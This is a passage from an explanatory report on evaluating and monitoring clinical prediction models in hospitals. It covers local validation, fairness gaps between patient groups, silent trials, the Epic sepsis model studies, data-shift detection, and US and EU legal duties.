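The deaths are estimates based on Dresden's overall death rate of 5.7 percent. The thresholds are far lower than those of Londschien and colleagues, who found outside data useful up to 10,000 to 50,000 patients. The different methods probably explain much of the difference. The Dresden experiment mixed 500 local patients with more than 100 times as many from Boston, so local patterns had little influence. Londschien and colleagues instead refitted a finished outside model to local patients. The Dresden results therefore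 support a simple local model over one trained on a crude mixture, but they don't show that it would beat a refitted outside model.

### A children's hospital that needed its own model

Sometimes adjustment cannot fix an outside model. The Dynamic Criticality Index consists of four neural networks that predict whether a child will be in intensive care or on an ordinary ward at different times 6 to 30 hours ahead. In data from many hospitals, their AUROCs were 0.946 to 0.948. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested them on 29,037 admissions to Children's National Hospital in Washington, where the AUROCs were 0.493 to 0.545, about the same as guessing. Recalibration would not have helped, because it does not change how patients are ranked by predicted risk. New networks built on the hospital's own data with the same inputs and methods reached 0.906 to 0.944.

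Local rules may account for part of the failure. The hospital automatically sends children to intensive care if they are under three and need continuous drugs to open their airways, or if they are any age and need hourly neurological checks. Such a complete failure is still surprising, because the model's inputs include treatments that are much more common in intensive care. The failure could also come from a mismatch in how the two datasets coded drugs or measurements, which the comparison doesn't rule out. A hospital with a similar result should check its data conversion before it pays for a new model.

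The local networks' high AUROCs also overstate their performance, because most children stay where they are, which makes their location easy to predict. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of all future intensive care, the networks correctly predicted 73 to 81 percent of moves from a ward to the ICU, the cases where a warning matters most. More than 40 percent of the patients were Black, but the study reports no results by race.

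### Scarce deaths and unequal care

Developing a new model takes more data than many hospitals have. The Dutch researchers calculated that they needed 7,300 to 8,800 patients for a model with 52 inputs. Even large hospitals have too little data on small patient groups.

More local data won't help if the outcomes reflect unequal care. In the Boston emergency data that Lett and colleagues used, staff admitted 39 percent of white patients and 14 percent of Black patients. Age and severity may explain much of this difference. But if staff sent home some Black patients who needed a bed, the data label those patients as not needing admission. A model that is perfectly calibrated in every group would then repeat that mistake.

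Death is less affected by this problem because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing the illness, but unequal treatment can still change death rates. If late treatment raises group B's death rate from 9 to 12 percent, recalibrating the model to 12 percent gives accurate predictions under current care. Using those predictions in a warning system would rightly direct more attention to group B, but using them to ration treatment could penalise its patients for having received worse care. Before using deaths to adjust the model, the hospital should check how it treated the patients who died.

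Every adjustment also creates a new model that needs its own test. Fitting the intercept makes predicted and actual deaths equal among the patients used to fit it, so their equality there doesn't show how well the model will predict deaths in new patients. The hospital can fit the correction on one year's patients and test it on the next year's. If it has too few deaths for that, it can use cross-validation. The test should again cover each patient group separately, since a shared correction can improve predictions overall while making them worse for a minority group.

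Even unadjusted models often go without such testing. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into practice. Developers had assessed calibration for 32 percent of them during development and internal testing, and only 27 percent had undergone external validation.

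## Deciding on use, monitoring and legal duties

A model that does well on old records may still perform poorly on live data or raise more false alarms than its benefits justify. A hospital can check this by running the model on live data before anyone acts on its predictions. The hospital then decides whether to use, restrict, adjust or reject the model. If it uses the model, it needs to keep testing it, because patients and clinical practice change.

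### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model receives live data and stores its predictions, but staff don't see them. The trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as readings that nurses enter too late for the model to use. It also shows how many alerts each shift would receive. Because staff can't react to the predictions, the outcomes still reflect ordinary care.

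The evaluator compares the model with current practice, such as the severity score the hospital already uses, and with a local benchmark model. Suppose a six-month trial covers 1,500 patients, of whom 120 die, and each tool flags 300 patients.

| | All deaths missed | Group A (100 deaths) | Group B (20 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 42 (35%) | 32 (32%) | 10 (50%) |
| Imported model | 30 (25%) | 22 (22%) | 8 (40%) |
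| Local model | 28 (23%) | 21 (21%) | 7 (35%) |

Before the trial, the hospital set three limits. The model had to miss fewer deaths than the existing score overall, miss no more in either group, and keep the difference between the groups in the share of deaths missed to at most 10 percentage points. It meets the first two limits, but the gap is 18 points. The existing score has the same gap and missed two more deaths in group B, so rejecting the model because of its gap would leave that group with a less accurate tool for detecting deaths. A hospital should therefore decide in advance what to do if a model improves care for every group without narrowing the gap.

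| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| Better than current practice, and within the limits for every group large enough to judge | Use the model |
| Within the limits only in some wards or for some purposes | Restrict it to those |
| Ranks patients well, but predicted risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate, then test on new patients |
| Clearly breaks a limit, and the evaluator has found a cause that someone can correct | Correct the cause and repeat the trial |
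| No better than current practice, or clearly breaks a limit with no remedy | Reject the model |

A restriction can limit what a model is used for, as well as where. For example, a hospital might use a model to prompt extra checks but forbid its use in deciding who gets a ventilator.

### When a group is too small for a verdict

With 20 deaths in group B, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 61 percent. At 40 deaths a year, the hospital would need about five years to collect the roughly 208 deaths needed to detect a 10-point gap reliably. It can't wait that long, but it should record "no verdict" on the model's fairness rather than record the model as fair.

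The hospital can still learn something about the group. Clinicians can read the charts of the eight patients whose deaths the model missed and look for a common cause, such as a missing test. The evaluator can check the group's calibration and sensor readings, since these checks also use data from survivors. Other hospitals with similar patients and practices can run the same analysis and share their counts.

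What the hospital should do in the meantime depends on how it would use the model. If the model only adds alerts to existing checks, the hospital can use it for everyone, as long as staff don't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Switching it off for group B alone would deny those patients any benefit. If the model would help to ration treatment, the lack of evidence is a good reason not to use it. In either case, the hospital should set a date to review the deaths recorded by then.

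### The Epic Sepsis Model

Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of health record software, before anyone outside the company had published a thorough test of it. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, a logistic regression that Epic released in 2018.

*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis even though it produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations.

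One weakness was that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on them may come too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it uses boosted decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, with a standard clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

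*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The threshold at each system was the score that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
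| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better at every site than the original, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. But the threshold varied so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. Michigan would have missed far more than 40 percent of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, where patients tend to be more complex and more often develop sepsis after admission. This matters for ICUs because the study did not report results for intensive care separately.

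The last row matters because the model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. The study therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count. If we include them as missed cases, the model detected about 42 percent of all sepsis at Michigan, not 60 percent. But an alert might have added little for these patients, because they were already ill when they arrived.

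Alerts were also frequent. Staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

Wong and colleagues compared the AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. This is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients by risk, but it doesn't establish that the groups have equal miss rates at each site. Only 53 of the sepsis cases in Oregon were in Black patients, so an estimated miss rate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

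All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients before using it, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, not only those for sepsis, had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

### What to monitor after the model goes live

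| What to monitor | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: missing values, units, number of tests | Daily or weekly | Broken data feeds, new equipment, new testing habits |
| Predictions: average risk, share of patients flagged | Weekly | A change in the patients or in several inputs at once |
| Outcomes: calibration, missed deaths, false alarms | Every few months | A change in what the same measurements mean |
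| Group gaps | Yearly, with running totals | Unequal errors that appear or grow |
| Response: time from alert to treatment, by group | Every few months | Unequal care despite equal alerts |

The intervals are suggestions, and they differ because some measures have more data than others. A hospital collects thousands of heart rates a day, but group B in the example has about three deaths a month, so a monthly chart of its miss rate would mostly show random variation.

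Monitoring a model's inputs can't replace monitoring patients' outcomes. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same measurements, the inputs may look unchanged while every predicted risk of death becomes too high.

#### Detecting shifts at seven Toronto hospitals

Hospitals would like to be warned that a model has deteriorated before enough patients have died to show it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to provide this warning, using records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The study's neural network predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

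Their monitoring program compares the network's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic Singh and colleagues used to compare eICU hospitals. The program does not require patient outcomes, so it can raise an alarm within days. The researchers applied it to a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

A change in how often staff ordered a test could matter more than a change in the test itself. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, and the program detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected shifts when the numbers of BNP tests (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer tests (a marker of blood clotting) changed. After these shifts, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The program found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but the moving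 window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. Tuning a model to each hospital's type improved results at six of the seven hospitals.

Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the network whenever the program detected a shift, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best version used the latest 60 days of data, and longer training made the network lose older patterns. They report that updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the network unchanged. Updating may well have helped, but a gain this large is implausible. Even if the updated network had been perfect, the unchanged one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, yet the network scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the diagnosis groups that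 the paper describes.

The study covered ward patients, not intensive care patients, and it compared groups by age, sex and diagnosis but not by race. A program that compares all patients at once could miss a shift that affects only a small group. A hospital could run it separately for each group, but the best version needed 1,000 hospital stays for each comparison, which might take years to collect for a small group.

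#### A gap that follows recording habits

Monitoring by race and sex alone can miss a large gap in performance. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* examined two models used to compare ICUs by their expected deaths. For the newer model, the AUROC differed by only 0.003 between the sexes and by 0.012 across racial groups.

The researchers then grouped patients by how their ICU recorded the Glasgow Coma Scale. Staff can't assess consciousness properly in a heavily sedated patient and should record the score as missing, but some enter 3, the value for a deep coma. The study compared the 5 percent of ICUs that recorded a 3 most often with the 5 percent that did so least often, using a risk threshold of 5 percent.

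| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, ICUs that record 3 most often | 35.6% | 17.8% |
| False positive rate, ICUs that record 3 least often | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| False negative rate, ICUs that record 3 most often | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| False negative rate, ICUs that record 3 least often | 31.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers emphasised that the newer model, designed to cope with such habits, halved false alarms in the first group of ICUs. But a gap of about 17 percentage points in missed deaths remained, compared with 23 for the older model. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in the patients, since an ICU with fewer coma scores of 3 may have fewer patients in a coma. The paper doesn't report group sizes, so the uncertainty in these figures is unknown. Even so, a hospital should also monitor the model's performance by recording habit, ward and device.

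### How treatment distorts the outcome data

Once staff act on a model's alerts, its apparent errors partly depend on how they respond. Suppose two equally large groups each include 100 patients who would die without alerts, and the model flags 75 of them in each group. In group 1, staff respond quickly and save 15 of the flagged patients. In group 2, they respond too late to save anyone.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
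|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 85 | 100 |
| Deaths the model missed | 25 | 25 |
| Recorded false negative rate | 29% | 25% |

The model now appears to work worse for group 1, the only group it helped. The 15 survivors also count as false alarms. If a developer retrains the model on these records, the model may rate similar patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

Sepsis alerts can distort the data in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, and another 10 have failing organs for a different reason. If the alerts prompt staff to order cultures and give antibiotics for those 10, they also count as sepsis cases. The share of alerts counted as correct rises from 20 to 30 percent, although the model is no better.

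Wong and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates with earlier ones and found no significant change. The hospitals had already used the older version for alerts, so the new one was less likely to change staff behaviour than a first alert system. A large distortion is therefore less likely, but a small one is still possible.

A hospital can limit the problem by recording every alert and what staff did about it. It should keep the silent trial's results as a reference. It should also report missed deaths per 1,000 patients in each group, because alerts do not directly affect patients whom the model never flags. In the example, this figure is the same in both groups. If nobody yet knows whether the alerts help, then with ethical approval the hospital could also withhold them from some patients at random to measure their effect on deaths directly.

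### Reporting standards

Three sets of guidance help a hospital judge a published study or write up its own.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction model studies. Researchers who follow it describe the hospitals involved and any differences between the development and test data. They also report performance in key patient groups with confidence intervals, explain any steps they took to address fairness, and give results on variation between hospitals if they examined it.

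PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers assess a study's quality. It covers the participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis, with separate questions for developing and testing a model. Readers also judge whether the study's patients and setting match their intended use. A well-conducted study of Dutch heart surgery patients might therefore rate well for quality but poorly for relevance to a general ICU in Texas.

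STANDING Together (2024) makes 29 recommendations for creating and using datasets. Creators should document who is in the dataset, who is missing and how they recorded attributes such as race. Users should name in advance the groups at risk of harm and report how the model performs for each.

All three are voluntary, and they improve what readers can learn without setting a maximum acceptable gap.

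### US law on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists hospitals, clinics, insurers and state Medicaid agencies among those bound by it. Because Medicare payments count as federal money, the law covers almost every US hospital.

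A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. The ban took effect on 5 July 2024. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Almost all ICU mortality models use age, so this duty covers them. When HHS judges whether a hospital's efforts are reasonable, it can consider the hospital's size, the information it received from the developer, and whether it has a process for evaluating its tools.

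These duties remained in force in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions. In June 2026, HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, national origin, age and disability, and its remaining protections on sex.

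A second change makes it unclear how HHS would respond to an unintended racial gap under Section 1557. Most fairness gaps are unintended, and lawyers call the unequal effect of a neutral policy "disparate impact". On 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. It will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI, and Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* counts Section 1557 among the laws that follow the disparate-impact model.

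HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly. A hospital that wants separate thresholds or corrections by race should get legal advice first. Correcting a sensor or a data feed carries much less legal risk.

### US rules on transparency and devices

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include the intended patients, the training data, known risks, and how the developer tested the tool and would monitor it. *Decision Support Interventions*, from ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, explains that the duty covered only tools that developers supplied as part of a certified product. It did not cover models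 that hospitals built themselves.

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which was due on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). Hospitals keep their duty under Section 1557 but lose a standard source of information for meeting it. They can write the same 31 items into their contracts with vendors.

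The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Under FDA guidance from 2022, software that warns of time-critical events such as sepsis counted as a device. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026, so a hospital should ask the vendor how it classifies the product and why.

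FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 lets manufacturers get planned updates authorised in advance, including updates that differ between hospitals, which is useful for locally tuned models. The agency's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends testing on data from several sites and reporting results by patient group. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they need the agency's authorisation to sell many devices.

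### The EU AI Act and local testing

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties apply later. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as most software that guides treatment does. Manufacturers must manage risks, use data suited to the places where the device is meant to be used, and monitor it after sale. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and, where they control the input data, ensure that the data suit the system's purpose.

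| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals and others with federal health funding | Not to discriminate through decision tools | 5 July 2024 |
| The same rule | The same organisations | Identify tools with protected traits as inputs, and reduce the risk | 1 May 2025 |
| US certification rules | Developers of certified record software | Give users 31 facts about each predictive tool | January 2025, until HTI-5 takes effect |
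| EU AI Act, medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Duties for high-risk AI | 2 August 2027 in the Act as adopted |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the last date to 2 August 2028, so manufacturers and hospitals need to check which date applies to them.

None of these rules explicitly requires testing a model's accuracy or fairness gaps at each hospital that uses it. Section 1557 comes closest in the US, because a local test by patient group is an obvious way to show reasonable effort, but a hospital could try to meet the duty in other ways. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and only 44 percent had checked them for bias.
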